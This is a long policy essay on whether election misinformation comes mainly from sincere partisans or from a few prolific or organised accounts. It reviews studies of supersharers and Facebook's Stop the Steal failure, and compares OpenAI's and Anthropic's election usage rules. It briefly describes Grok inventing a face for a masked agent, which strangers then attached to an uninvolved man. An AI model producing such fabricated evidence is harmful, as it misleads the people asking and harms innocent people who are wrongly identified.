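Critics of the free-expression view point out that the First Amendment restrains the government, not companies, and that a chatbot's refusal carries no legal penalty. The voter can write her own post or try another chatbot. The Future of Free Speech concedes that international human rights law does not bind companies either, and that nobody is sure how standards developed for public expression apply to a private exchange with a machine.

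Its answer is that companies still have responsibilities. Under UN principles on business, they should avoid infringing people's rights, and Google, Anthropic and Meta have publicly committed to human rights standards. Competition may not help much if several chatbots refuse the same requests, as the Oversight Board's findings suggest. This is a good argument for clear rules that apply equally to all sides, but it does not establish that anyone has a right to a particular piece of writing. A company also does not take a side by declining the same kind of request from every party.

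A stronger reply separates opinions from evidence. The voter could ask a chatbot to help her describe the wrong name lighting up, which is her testimony, or argue that somebody rigged the machine, which is her interpretation. She could also ask it for a realistic photograph of the screen because she forgot to take one. If the model declines to make the photograph, she can still say everything she believes. The model withholds only a record of something no camera captured, which readers would give more weight than her word.

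The same reasoning applies to the masked agent in Minneapolis. If Grok had refused and explained why it could not recover his face, it would have served the people asking better than it did by giving them a picture, and anyone could still have condemned the shooting.

Free-speech advocates can answer that the boundary is less clear than these examples suggest. Kohls's video was both a fabricated recording and a joke about a candidate. Mendez noted that ordinary people had mistaken such parodies for real recordings, so a rule against convincing fabrications would catch satire too. Stras warned that it is hard to say where factual speech ends and opinion begins, because opinions often imply facts. Charts raise the same difficulty, since the choice of starting date may be either an argument or a trick. The distinction therefore works best when someone asks for an invented record of a particular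 event, such as the most damaging images from Minneapolis, and poorly when someone asks for an interpretation of real information.

People harmed by false claims also have interests. Strangers gave an invented face the name Steve Grove, which a man in Springfield happened to share. Article 19 allows speech to be restricted to protect reputations, so defenders of free expression cannot dismiss his interests. Mendez answered that defamation, privacy and copyright laws already give injured people a remedy, and that the public can correct falsehoods by speaking up.

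Grove could sue only after the harm was done, and he would first have to find out who the pictures came from. A false claim that a county rigged its voting machines could mislead thousands of voters, but it may not injure any one person enough for a lawsuit.

Correction works better when someone knows whom to reach. Before Mackey posted his memes, the Clinton campaign had contacted the company that supplied its text-messaging software. About 5,000 people texted "Hillary" to the advertised number, and about 98 per cent of them received an automatic reply saying that the advertisement did not come from the campaign. Stras likewise observed that Minnesota has contact details for everyone on supervised release and could simply tell them whether they may vote. Nobody has contact details for everyone who has seen a rumour about a voting machine.

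Mendez relied partly on an expert who named two tools that could correct falsehoods at scale: Grok and Community Notes, the system on X through which users add context to posts. Just over four months later, Grok produced the faces. So the objection that correction can be slow or unreliable is serious. But it is a better argument for preventing invented evidence than for policing opinions, because Grove's trouble came from a picture and a name, not from anyone's view of immigration enforcement.

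### Where the view draws its own line

Few defenders of free expression want a chatbot to do everything a user asks. The Future of Free Speech calls safeguards against uses such as incitement to violence "natural and necessary". In elections, the least controversial restriction would be one on false voting dates. Mendez suggested that California could limit its law to demonstrable falsehoods about the time, date, place or manner of voting, and cited the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who distinguishes lies about election procedures from lies about campaigns and government officials.

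Even this line is less secure in law than it looks. The Supreme Court has said that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Stras read that as permission only within the limits of the First Amendment, and held that false statements about voting are not automatically unprotected. But the dispute before him was about who may vote, a legal question with arguments on both sides, and there is no comparable argument for saying that an election is on Wednesday when the ballot papers say Tuesday.

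The other likely limit is invented evidence about a named person. It resembles the false and damaging statements that defamation law has long covered, and it harms an innocent person. Satire needs some room here, because a talking cartoon of a senator isn't presented as a record of real events the way a realistic recording of a private citizen confessing to a crime is.

An AI company can observe both limits without accusing anyone of lying. Someone who sincerely believes that people can vote by text is better off with the correct voting instructions than with a well-designed meme, and the company can give her those instructions without asking her to prove she was honest.

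## Whether the content comes from sincere crowds or a few prolific accounts

A company could warn or restrict a few thousand people one at a time, but not millions of voters who each post one misleading story. The claim that sincere partisans are the harder problem is therefore stronger if misleading content comes from a broad crowd than if a few accounts post most of it. Research on the 2020 US election and on COVID-19 vaccines supports both possibilities, largely because the researchers counted different things.

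### Who the supersharers were

The most striking evidence of concentration comes from *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024). The researchers matched voter records to Twitter accounts by full name and location, which gave them a panel of 664,391 registered US voters who were active on Twitter between August and November 2020. They then counted the panel's links to political stories on fake news sites, meaning sites that look like news outlets but lack editorial processes for ensuring accuracy. A group of 2,107 people, whom the researchers call supersharers, made up 0.3 per cent of the panel and posted 80 per cent of these links.

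The researchers chose the 80 per cent threshold, and a minority of heavy users posts most political links of any kind. But 11,199 people, 1.7 per cent of the panel, accounted for 80 per cent of the links to other political news. The group that accounted for the same share of fake news links was less than a fifth of that size.

The average supersharer was 58 years old, 17 years older than the average panel member. The group was 59 per cent women and 64 per cent registered Republicans, and a disproportionate number lived in Florida, Arizona and Texas. Supersharers posted almost 16 political links a day on average, fewer than three of them to fake news sites.

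Someone who posts that much might be a bot or a paid operative, so the researchers looked for signs of automation. Bot-detection software and manual checks suggested that at most about 7 per cent of supersharers were bots. Supersharers' posting hours and the gaps between their posts resembled other people's, and they were no more likely to use apps that support automation. The main difference was that three-quarters of their posts were retweets, compared with a third for the whole panel. More sophisticated automation remains possible, but the simplest explanation is that these people repeatedly retweeted by hand.

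About 5.2 per cent of the registered voters in the panel followed at least one supersharer, and supersharers supplied about a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.4 per cent of Americans on Twitter followed an account run by Russia's influence campaign in 2016. The two figures come from different years and populations, but the supersharers, some 2,000 voters, seem to have had a reach similar to that of a state operation.

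The study found no evidence that anyone directed the supersharers, and could not establish their motives. They may have been activists, careless readers or people who meant to misinform. Many could be sincere partisans, and if so, a small number of such people did most of the sharing. The researchers suggest that the lack of automation may explain why many supersharers survived Twitter's purges of inauthentic accounts. They also think a limit on retweets, or measures aimed at supersharers, could greatly reduce exposure to fake news while affecting very few people.

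An AI developer would gain much less from this concentration. People don't need a chatbot to retweet, and the developer cannot see which of its users post 16 political links a day. The supersharers mostly distributed articles that other people had written, so the study provides little evidence about who produces misleading content. Like most studies of exposure, it also left out claims that people wrote themselves, such as a voter's story about her own ballot.

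### Repeat spreaders and the accounts behind them

Counting stories instead of links captures such home-made claims. In *Repeat Spreaders and Election Delegitimization*, Kennedy, Wack and colleagues (2022) used reports that researchers had made in real time during the 2020 campaign to collect tweets about 456 misleading stories, 307 of which cast doubt on the election's legitimacy. The collection contains more than 49 million tweets, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers release comprehensive Twitter dataset of false claims about the 2020 election*. Not all of the tweets are false, because people also asked questions, posted corrections and mentioned true facts that added to a false impression.

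The researchers then looked for repeat spreaders, accounts that were influential in one story after another. All but two of the top 100 supported Trump. During the campaign, the Election Integrity Partnership's *Repeat Offenders* had already identified several verified American accounts that kept amplifying misinformation about voting. These accounts often took it from partisan outlets such as Gateway Pundit and Breitbart, which put a misleading slant on factual reports from local news. Kennedy and colleagues recommend strike rules, under which a platform penalises accounts that repeatedly break its policies.

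Repeat spreaders and supersharers are not necessarily the same people, since an account can post constantly without having much influence. Science Feedback's *Following the misinformation URL trail to identify key spreaders* found that the 100 accounts that posted the most misinformation links drew only 1.1 per cent of the interactions in its sample, though that is about 11 times their share of the accounts.

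As SharpieGate showed, influential accounts also depend on others for material. In their 2023 study of how fraud stories moved people to act, Prochaska and colleagues found that voters' first-hand stories spread widely because they made the fraud claims look legitimate. Restricting the influencers would make it harder for these stories to reach a large audience, but people would still be able to write them.

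Twitter's experience with COVID-19 suggests that restricting prominent accounts may not be enough. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* compares communities of vaccine-sceptical accounts before and after Twitter introduced strike rules. These communities' share of tweets in the sample rose from roughly 25 per cent before the rules to about 60 per cent at the end of 2022. While accounts could receive up to five strikes, every sceptical community except that of prominent American sceptics became more active than the researchers had projected. The rules may therefore have restrained the best-known accounts while lesser-known ones became more active.

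This is some of the better evidence that others take over when a company restricts the leading spreaders. It conflicts with what happened after the attack on the Capitol, when Twitter removed 70,000 accounts and less misinformation circulated. The results may differ because of the number of accounts removed, or because of the subject, since people had new reasons to argue about vaccines for two years.

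### Campaigns that unpaid users carried

Facebook's records show who saw a post as well as who shared it, information that Twitter studies lack. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, analysed about a billion posts that American adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. Most content spread from Pages, which organisations and celebrities use to reach an unlimited number of followers. Misinformation travelled more slowly, from friend to friend along long chains. A small number of active users kept these chains going and together reached millions of people.

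Facebook's rules probably helped produce this pattern. The company reduced the visibility of Pages that received two strikes for misinformation within 90 days and of Groups that received three, but the policy was not aimed at individual users. González-Bailón and colleagues call this an enforcement gap. Ordinary users may have mattered so much partly because Facebook had made the easier routes, Pages and Groups, less effective. The same study might find a different pattern under different rules.

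Organised campaigns used these friend-to-friend routes too. Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, examined 49 networks that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had caught deceiving people about who ran them. The networks reached at least 37 million American Facebook users, and three of them accounted for most of that audience.

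The political network with the widest reach belonged to Rally Forge, a marketing firm that worked for the conservative group Turning Point USA and posed as ordinary Americans. Its own accounts reached 1.3 million people, and reshares by users unconnected to the firm raised the total to 13.4 million. This resharing took relatively few people, since less than 6 per cent of the Facebook users who saw posts from any of the networks reshared one.

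Rally Forge's campaign would count as organised in a study of who wrote the posts, but mostly as the work of unpaid users in a study of who spread them. Who wrote the posts matters more to an AI developer. If Rally Forge had used a chatbot, the firm would have been the customer, and the people who spread its posts to another 12 million users would not have needed one to reshare them. This supports the case for developers to keep looking for organised campaigns. However, Appel and colleagues could study only networks that Meta had caught, and they could not tell whether the people who reshared the posts believed them.

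### Misleading stories that were not false

Studies of concentration usually begin with a list of untrustworthy sources or false stories, and the vaccine debate shows how much the choice of list and denominator can affect the result. In 2021 a widely repeated claim held that 12 people were responsible for most anti-vaccine misinformation. Facebook's *How We're Taking Action Against Vaccine Misinformation Superspreaders* (2021) replied that they accounted for about 0.05 per cent of views of vaccine-related content on the platform, and that the claim rested on 483 pieces of content from 30 groups. Facebook had an interest in a low figure, and it lowered the figure by counting all views of vaccine-related posts, including accurate ones, in the denominator. Twelve people could account for a large share of the misinformation in some groups but a tiny share of everything users saw about vaccines.

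Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, avoided this problem by estimating the impact of each story, whether or not it was false. They multiplied a story's exposure by its persuasive effect, reasoning that a story has a large impact only if many people see it and it changes their minds.

The researchers measured exposure using Facebook's figures for 13,206 links about vaccines in the first three months of 2021. To estimate persuasive effect, they tested the headlines of 130 vaccine stories on thousands of people and measured how each headline changed people's intention to get vaccinated. Other participants rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility and political slant. The researchers then used crowdsourcing and machine learning to extend the results to all the links.

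CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from an American research centre on infectious diseases, gives the figures needed to estimate the effect of the flagged stories, which fact-checkers had marked as misinformation. These stories received 8.7 million views. Facebook had about 233 million American users, so that is 0.037 views per user, or one view for every 27 users. In the experiments, false claims about the vaccine lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by about 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying 0.037 by 1.5 gives a drop of about 0.06 points per user, close to the researchers' own estimate of 0.05.

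Vaccine-sceptical stories that fact-checkers had not flagged were less persuasive per view than flagged ones, but were viewed hundreds of millions of times. Allen and colleagues estimated that the unflagged stories lowered vaccination intentions by 2.28 points per user, 46 times as much as the flagged stories did. One *Chicago Tribune* article, headlined "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", received more than six times as many views as all the flagged stories combined, so its total effect would have been larger even if each view had only a sixth of the effect.

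The estimates measure people's stated intentions to get vaccinated, not whether they did. Adding up the effects of every view also assumes that a person's fifth alarming headline is as persuasive as the first. But the estimates for both groups of stories share these weaknesses, which would have to affect the two very differently to close a 46-fold gap.

The result is strong evidence that content can mislead many people without being false. It is weaker evidence that such content comes from a sincere crowd, because many of the most-viewed stories came from mainstream news outlets. The *Tribune*'s journalists were professionals reporting a real death, not propagandists. Partisans may have added their own conclusions when they shared the article, but the study did not measure this. An AI developer's check for false statements would find nothing wrong with an accurate summary of the article.

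Exposure to known untrustworthy sources was also concentrated in 2020. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) measured what all active American adults on the two platforms saw from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. On Facebook, such sources supplied 1.1 per cent of what the median user saw, while 23 per cent of users received nearly 80 per cent of the content from these sources, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). The researchers also removed most of this content from the feeds of some consenting users for three months and detected no change in their beliefs or attitudes.

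Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation and wrote the UTS article, points out that the study counted a source as untrustworthy only after fact-checkers had caught it twice. The study could not measure exposure to content that fact-checkers missed, and Allen and colleagues found that such content accounted for most of the effect. A list built this way tends to include prolific accounts and leave out a voter who posts one misleading story, so some of the concentration in these studies probably comes from how researchers identify misleading content.

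### Whether people believe what they share

People who share a false story may not believe it. David Rand, who co-wrote the vaccine study, and the psychologist Gordon Pennycook argue that many people share false news because they are not thinking about accuracy. On this inattention account, most people would rather share true stories, but they decide quickly and respond to other things, such as whether a story is funny or supports their side.

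The main evidence comes from experiments with accuracy prompts, which ask people to consider whether a post is true before they share anything. People who see a prompt become better at telling true news from false when they choose what to share, both in surveys and on social media. A prompt should have little effect on someone who already knows a story is false and wants to spread it anyway.

Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing*, put more weight on hostility between parties. They compared American Twitter users' survey answers with the news they had shared, and linked fake news sharing to dislike of political opponents. Brookings' *How partisan polarization drives the spread of fake news* contrasts this explanation with an "ignorance" account much like Pennycook and Rand's. In the partisan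 account, people choose a story because it damages the other side.

The study is correlational, and the researchers told PsyPost, in *New study suggests that people share fake news on Twitter*, that they were reluctant to make strong causal claims from it. The two accounts can also both be true. A voter who dislikes Democrats may be less likely to question a story about Democratic fraud, but might still stop and check it if prompted.

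More recently, Marie and Petersen (2025), in *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*, combined a field study of news sharing on Twitter with two online experiments, each with more than 1,600 participants. They found that people also share more partisan news when they think their audience agrees with them politically. Someone might therefore post a story in a group of fellow Republicans but not mention it at work, even though she believes it equally in both places.

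None of this research shows how many sharers believe what they post. If the inattention account is right, many of them have not formed a view, so there are fewer sincere partisans than the number of shares suggests. But the account applies best to quick decisions such as retweeting. Someone who asks a chatbot to turn her neighbours' complaints into a chart has thought about the subject for longer, so inattention probably explains less of what AI developers see. Partisan motives are likely to matter more in such requests, but a person with those motives may either believe the content or not care whether it is true.

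Money is another motive, and 36 of the 49 networks that Appel and colleagues studied were run for profit. One group in Kosovo used a hijacked comedy Page and six fake accounts to post memes and links to websites that copied articles from Fox News. Users unconnected to the group reshared its posts hundreds of thousands of times. The case shows that people with no stake in an election can make money by imitating partisans, and that real partisans will help them. It does not show how advertising income affects someone who already believes in the cause. An influencer who earns money from every view may be sincere, but the definition of a sincere partisan excludes people who act for pay.

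### People who are good at making charts

Some partisans have professional skills, which puts them between the voter with a touchscreen story and the staff of a propaganda agency. In *Data Visualization Influencers*, Priya Dhawka and Nina Lutz of the University of Washington examined 17 accounts on X that posted charts and other graphics during the first 100 days of Donald Trump's second term. The owners of eight accounts advertised academic backgrounds, ranging from doctoral student to tenured professor. Two of the largest accounts, those of Elon Musk and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting agency he ran, shared other people's charts and made none of their own.

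Dhawka and Lutz coded 252 graphics in detail. Many charts started or ended on dates that suited the argument, or credited a president with every rise and fall during his term. Charts that compared immigration under Joe Biden and Trump, for example, largely ignored the effect of COVID-19 quarantine rules on who could enter the country. About 46 per cent of the graphics named no data source. One of the most prominent makers, an anonymous account called fentasyl, watermarked its charts with its name but did not say where the numbers came from. Musk frequently promoted these charts.

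The accounts questioned one another's data and pointed out mistakes in reasoning, which is not how a disciplined campaign behaves. A professor affiliated with a conservative think tank posted charts that challenged the supposed benefits of DOGE's cuts, and another used charts to correct stereotypes about churchgoers. Accounts with academic backgrounds were also more likely to cite their sources. At least some of these people seem to have cared whether their charts were right, although Dhawka and Lutz think chart makers may have motives they do not disclose. The researchers call the charts propagandist because of their role in political debate, whatever their makers intended.

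The sample is small and has no left-wing group for comparison. Dhawka followed prominent right-wing accounts, one of which had published a list of recommended chart makers, and then added others with at least 10,000 followers. The researchers assumed that the graphics were partisan because of the accounts that posted them. They could not fact-check every graphic, and a missing source does not prove that a chart is wrong. The 46 per cent figure therefore describes these accounts and cannot be applied to political charts in general.

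The study also did not examine whether anyone had used AI, and it calls for research on AI-generated charts. Finding government data, choosing a period and drawing a convincing graph used to take some skill, which limited how many people could do it. A chatbot can now do most of this for a voter who has never used a spreadsheet. If many voters use chatbots this way, more people will make misleading charts than the studies of 2020 suggest, even if a few large accounts still decide which charts most people see.

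## Whether rules written for malicious actors can reach sincere ones

After the 2020 US election, Facebook's staff could see who ran each group, who had invited its members and which members were in touch with one another. They still failed to contain Stop the Steal, the movement that falsely claimed Democrats had stolen the election from Donald Trump. In March 2021 an internal task force circulated a report on the failure, and BuzzFeed News published the full text a month later. The report details what happened when Facebook applied rules written for bad actors to people who were mostly who they said they were.

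### Why Facebook's rules missed Stop the Steal

The first Stop the Steal group appeared on election night. When Facebook removed it on 5 November, it had gained more than 300,000 members in a day and over a million people were waiting to join, according to BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20*. Staff had noticed the group because of the hate and incitement to violence in its comments, not its claim about the election. Copies soon replaced it.

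Moderators judged the copies one at a time. They could remove a group or page once its violations passed a threshold, but most individual posts broke no rule. A post claiming that the election was stolen is neither hate speech nor a threat, even if threats surround it. Staff saw the pattern only when they looked at the posts together. Nearly 43 per cent of Stop the Steal groups contained at least five items that Facebook classed as violence or incitement, compared with 0.89 per cent of civic groups in general. Different policies also covered different parts of the movement, so staff could not combine the strikes against it.

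Coordination was also hard to show. Rules against coordinated inauthentic behaviour didn't fit, because most of the groups' administrators used authentic accounts. Investigators found some organisers with the help of leads from outside Facebook. One of them, the activist Ali Alexander, avoided enforcement by choosing his words carefully and using posts that disappear after 24 hours. But across hundreds of groups and pages, staff found little evidence of a common plan except shared logos. Ordinary users had adopted the slogan and were promoting it themselves.

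The task force called this problem "coordinated authentic harm". Real people coordinate through grassroots or other genuine contacts, and each may say only what the rules allow, yet the movement as a whole does damage. The employees wrote that Stop the Steal had normalised hatred and the rejection of a fair election, and that this had led to harm offline. They admitted that Facebook had "little policy" for such cases.

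Their figures on invitations show why a policy would be difficult to write. Two-thirds of the people who joined Stop the Steal groups did so through an invitation. Just 0.3 per cent of inviters sent 30 per cent of the invitations, and each of these heavy inviters had invited more than 500 people. But 82 per cent of inviters had invited fewer than ten. If people accepted all invitations at about the same rate, the heavy inviters brought in roughly a fifth of the members and everyone else's invitations brought in nearly half. The remaining third joined without an invitation. (BuzzFeed News' own article credits 137 heavy inviters with two-thirds of the members, but the internal report gives that share for invitations from everybody.)

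A limit on invitations can affect someone who invites 500 people, but not someone who invites six friends. Facebook had already capped invitations at 100 per person per day, and it added a tighter hourly limit for some new groups, but the groups still grew substantially.

The heavy inviters were not entirely open about themselves either. Of the 137 in the largest group, 125 had probably obscured where they lived, and 88 ran other Stop the Steal groups. Media Matters, a liberal organisation that monitors conservative media, found it remarkable that employees with such data could call the coordination unclear. Joan Donovan, a disinformation researcher then at Harvard, told BuzzFeed News that Facebook had used inauthenticity as its test for acting, although the movement's leaders had hidden nothing and everyone had known for months that something like it was coming.

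The critics are right that Facebook had the evidence, but it was easier to interpret afterwards. The task force pointed out that a democratic or human rights movement may also recruit quickly through a few energetic people, and treated fast growth as a warning sign only when combined with hate and incitement. A movement that politely spread the same rumour about voting machines would not have stood out in this way.

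Media Matters quotes another internal study, first reported by NBC News, which found that vaccine hesitancy in the United States, like Stop the Steal, was "primarily driven by authentic actors and community building". In both cases, a few people accounted for much of the content and growth.

### What Facebook changed

The task force recommended defining coordination more broadly and adding milder responses, such as slowing a group's growth before anyone had to decide whether to remove it. Facebook's existing rules on coordination led mainly to punishment, which is hard to justify against someone who has broken no rule.

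Facebook staff had already tried this on the Patriot Party, a movement that grew out of Stop the Steal. When Facebook shut down a group and its members moved together to another, staff temporarily restricted the new group's features and also restricted the people who had posted and invited most. The Patriot Party never became as large as Stop the Steal, and the task force gave these measures much of the credit. But the new movement also had less famous leaders and was competing with Stop the Steal for supporters, so it might have stayed small anyway.

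In September 2021 Facebook announced a policy against what it called "coordinated social harm". According to Culliford (2021), the policy covers tightly organised networks of real users who systematically break Facebook's other rules to cause harm, on or off the platform. Facebook's *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks* (2021) describes the policy's first use, against accounts, pages and groups run by people associated with Querdenken, a German movement that opposed COVID-19 restrictions. Facebook removed about 150 accounts and pages, according to CyberScoop. Nathaniel Gleicher, Facebook's head of security policy, said the company was applying the policy very narrowly to avoid penalising like-minded people who had simply come together.

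Three months later the company, by then renamed Meta, announced removals for two other kinds of group behaviour. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) lists a network in Italy and France removed for brigading, in which many people swamp a target with hostile posts or comments, and one in Vietnam removed for mass reporting, in which people file complaints together to get someone else's content taken down. Real people can do both. Meta's *Security* page now describes taking down each "adversarial" network as a whole, which is close to what the task force wanted.

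Rules written for malicious actors also cover sincere people who organise and break other rules together. They don't cover a voter who tells her friends that a voting machine was rigged, or the friends who believe her. Gleicher's narrow approach excludes such people by design.

### How AI companies write their rules

An AI developer has less evidence than Facebook had, because it cannot see the groups where its users post. OpenAI restricts large-scale political campaigning whether or not it is honest, while Anthropic now allows most campaigning and concentrates on deception.

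OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid deceit, spam, impersonation, election interference and political campaigning. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as making or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, even if the support or opposition is only implied. The ban covers emails, text messages, automated calls, social media posts, comments and advertisements. It also covers messages tailored to particular voters, even if a person reviews each one before sending it. Users may not build a chatbot that talks to voters, or use OpenAI's tools to work out which message to send each voter.

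OpenAI applies the ban to every user, including people with no connection to a campaign. It permits internal work, such as memos, event planning, poll summaries and data analysis, and lets users brainstorm slogans and draft speeches or talking points for a person to deliver. The company says the limits are meant to give the public and governments time to adapt to AI. Before the 2024 elections, it gave a more specific reason for an earlier ban on campaigning applications, saying it did not yet know how effective its tools might be for "personalized persuasion".

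A rule about scale has a big advantage when users are sincere, because nobody has to decide whether a message is true or whether its sender believes it. But it is poorly suited to stopping misleading content. It probably prohibits a volunteer from making ten versions of an accurate leaflet for ten neighbourhoods, yet allows a single false post. OpenAI also does not specify how many messages count as "scaled". It tells campaigns to ask themselves whether they are setting up a workflow that produces messages at scale or distributes them automatically.

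Anthropic has loosened its rules on campaigning twice. In September 2025 it replaced a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content, after users said the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that the version in force since 12 November 2026 drops a ban on using people's individual profiles to target them with political messages.

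Anthropic's new usage policy adds a section on deceptive campaigns. *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the section brings together existing rules, and it cites state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms that had used Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. These are the organised campaigns described in the company's threat reports. The section forbids, for example, hiding who sponsors a message and creating fake people or news outlets "in order to mislead people" about where content comes from or how many people share a view. A sincere partisan who posts under her own name doesn't break either of these rules.

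But other parts of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* have no such limit. Users may not "generate or disseminate false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts", and the examples include information about election security. The rule does not require intent, knowledge or coordination. On paper, someone who asks Claude to write up a false story about a voting machine breaks the rule even if she sincerely believes the story. This counts against the simplest version of the claim about sincere partisans, that usage rules cover only malicious or coordinated use. Anthropic's rule is broader than the bill before the US Senate, which covers only people who knowingly distribute deceptive material.

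The policy of Grok's developer, SpaceXSI (2026), formerly xAI, aims to "maximize your control" over the service while keeping use lawful, responsible and "safe for humanity". The law excludes little here, since American courts rarely punish people for mistaken claims about voting machines, and what counts as responsible use is open to interpretation.

### One voter and four requests

The voter with the touchscreen story suspects that somebody rigged the machine to help Republicans. She asks a chatbot to tidy up her account of what she saw. Then she asks for a realistic picture of the screen, a template for other people's complaints, and fifty versions of her post. The table shows how OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules seem to apply to these requests.

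| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Tidied account | Allowed, because one person's post is not scaled messaging | Her observation is allowed, but stating as fact that the machine was rigged may be misleading information about election security |
| Realistic picture | ChatGPT should make a cartoon-like picture instead | Forbidden if readers would take it for a real photograph |
| Template | Allowed for complaints to officials, but not for mass messages against a party | Allowed if people fill in their own experiences |
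| Fifty versions | Forbidden as campaign messaging if they attack a party or candidate | Forbidden if they appear to come from fifty invented voters |

A ban on misleading information is awkward to apply to the voter's tidied account. The wrong name did light up, but on the morning of the election nobody may know yet whether the cause was bad calibration, her finger or something worse. To enforce its rule against her suspicion, Anthropic would have to investigate the machine or take the county's word for it. Under a milder reading of the rule, she could say that she suspects fraud but could not present it as established.

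OpenAI has a rule that fits the picture better. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that, since October, requests for images of election interference produce stylised illustrations instead of realistic ones, to reduce the risk that people mistake "an imagined scene" for documentary evidence. The voter can still illustrate her complaint, and OpenAI doesn't have to decide whether she is honest. However, the system has to recognise the request as one about election interference. A picture of a machine stealing votes plainly shows interference, but a picture of an ordinary voting screen with one name highlighted might not seem to, and it would serve her purpose just as well.

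The rule on undisclosed synthetic media in Anthropic's policy covers only material that falsely appears to come from a candidate, official, election authority, campaign or news outlet. The voter's picture would come from her, so only the general ban on misleading information applies. The picture would mislead anyone who took it for a photograph, even though she could argue that it shows what happened.

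The rules work worst for the template request. The template is a single short document, and whether it does good or harm depends on people the developer never sees. If it has blanks for the time, the place and what happened, it could help the county find a badly calibrated screen. If it already says that the machine switched the voter's choice, people who had a different problem, or none, may sign it, and their letters would mislead officials about how common the fault was. OpenAI bans fake voter letters and Anthropic bans fake people, but these letters would have real authors. MaidenGate grew in a similar way, from real people's replies to one woman's appeal.

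Fifty versions of a post may be harmless if the voter only wants to choose the best one. If she plans to publish them under fifty invented names, OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid it. The case is harder if she gives them to fifty real neighbours who agree with her. OpenAI's ban would still apply if the posts attacked Republicans, because it does not depend on who posts them. Posts that complained only about the county and its machines would not be campaign messaging under OpenAI's definition, although its rule against spam might apply. Anthropic's section on deceptive campaigns would not clearly cover the neighbours, who are real and believe what they are posting, but its wider ban would cover the posts if they were misleading. If each neighbour asked a chatbot for one post instead, OpenAI's limit on scale would not apply, because it concerns what a single workflow produces.

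SpaceXSI's general standards could allow all four requests or rule some of them out. They contain a promise of control and a duty to be responsible, but a user can't tell from these which requests are allowed.

### Whom the companies look for

A rule has little effect on people nobody checks. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to find possible violations of its election rules, and a threat intelligence team to investigate coordinated abuse. The voter isn't part of a coordinated effort, so the team has nothing to investigate. A classifier can look at content alone, so it could flag her request, but only if Anthropic has built it to treat sincere mistakes as violations.

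The November policy's changes to enforcement affect sincere users. As Rijo points out, Anthropic previously reserved the right to act when it learned of a violation, and now it can act when it suspects one. It also added warnings and limits to its list of penalties. A warning suits a sincere partisan much better than losing her account, because she can learn something from it. But a company that can act on suspicion, under a rule that requires no bad intent, has wide discretion over political speech, and free-speech advocates have reason to ask how it uses that discretion.

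Anthropic's published figures suggest that it rarely finds a violation. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on a sample of 250,000 conversations from one week before the election. About 0.51 per cent of US conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer app, were about elections or voting, and about 0.002 per cent contained requests that broke the company's election rules. In a sample of that size, 0.002 per cent is five conversations. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) says that more than 5 per cent of US conversations on election day were about elections or voting, and that misuse remained rare.

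If these figures include sincere mistakes, they are strong evidence against treating sincere partisans as a serious problem for Claude. Partisans may prefer to write their own posts or use other chatbots. But the figures may also be low because Anthropic mainly counts deliberate abuse. The rule, read literally, prohibits every request to write up a false rumour about a candidate or a voting machine, and it would be surprising if only one in 250 conversations about elections contained one. Anthropic does not say how it classified such requests, so the low rate shows that obvious election abuse is rare on Claude, but not how often people use it to make misleading content in good faith.

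### Harm that adds up from ordinary use

Even a perfect count of violations could miss part of the problem. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe explained why in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). People usually divide the dangers of AI into misuse, in which someone uses AI to do harm, and accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, so they lead policymakers to look for a culprit or a faulty machine. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third category, structural risk, which covers harm that comes from the way a technology changes people's surroundings and incentives, even if nobody at the last step is malicious or careless.

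Some of the harm that sincere partisans do fits the older categories. When Grok invented a face for the masked agent in Minneapolis, the harm was an accident, because the system failed to do what its users thought it could do. But suppose that 500 voters each ask a chatbot to reword their own complaint about a touchscreen more clearly, and it gives each of them an accurate paragraph. Nobody has misused the chatbot, and it has worked as intended. Readers then see 500 well-written complaints where they might once have seen 50, and some conclude that fraud is widespread, although the voting machines fail no more often than before. This harm is a structural risk, and someone reviewing any one of the conversations would find nothing wrong.

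The main safety frameworks pay little attention to this kind of harm. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide what safeguards a powerful model needs before release. The first version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, saying it would address the risk in other ways, including its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations. The revised framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and a rumour about voting machines would almost never meet that standard.

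The removal matters less for sincere partisans than it may seem to. The old category concerned how persuasive a model's output was, for instance compared with human writing. A model that writes no better than a competent journalist could pass such a test and still help millions of people publish their mistakes. The measures that replaced the category are aimed at large campaigns and covert operators, so they also do little about many small, honest requests.

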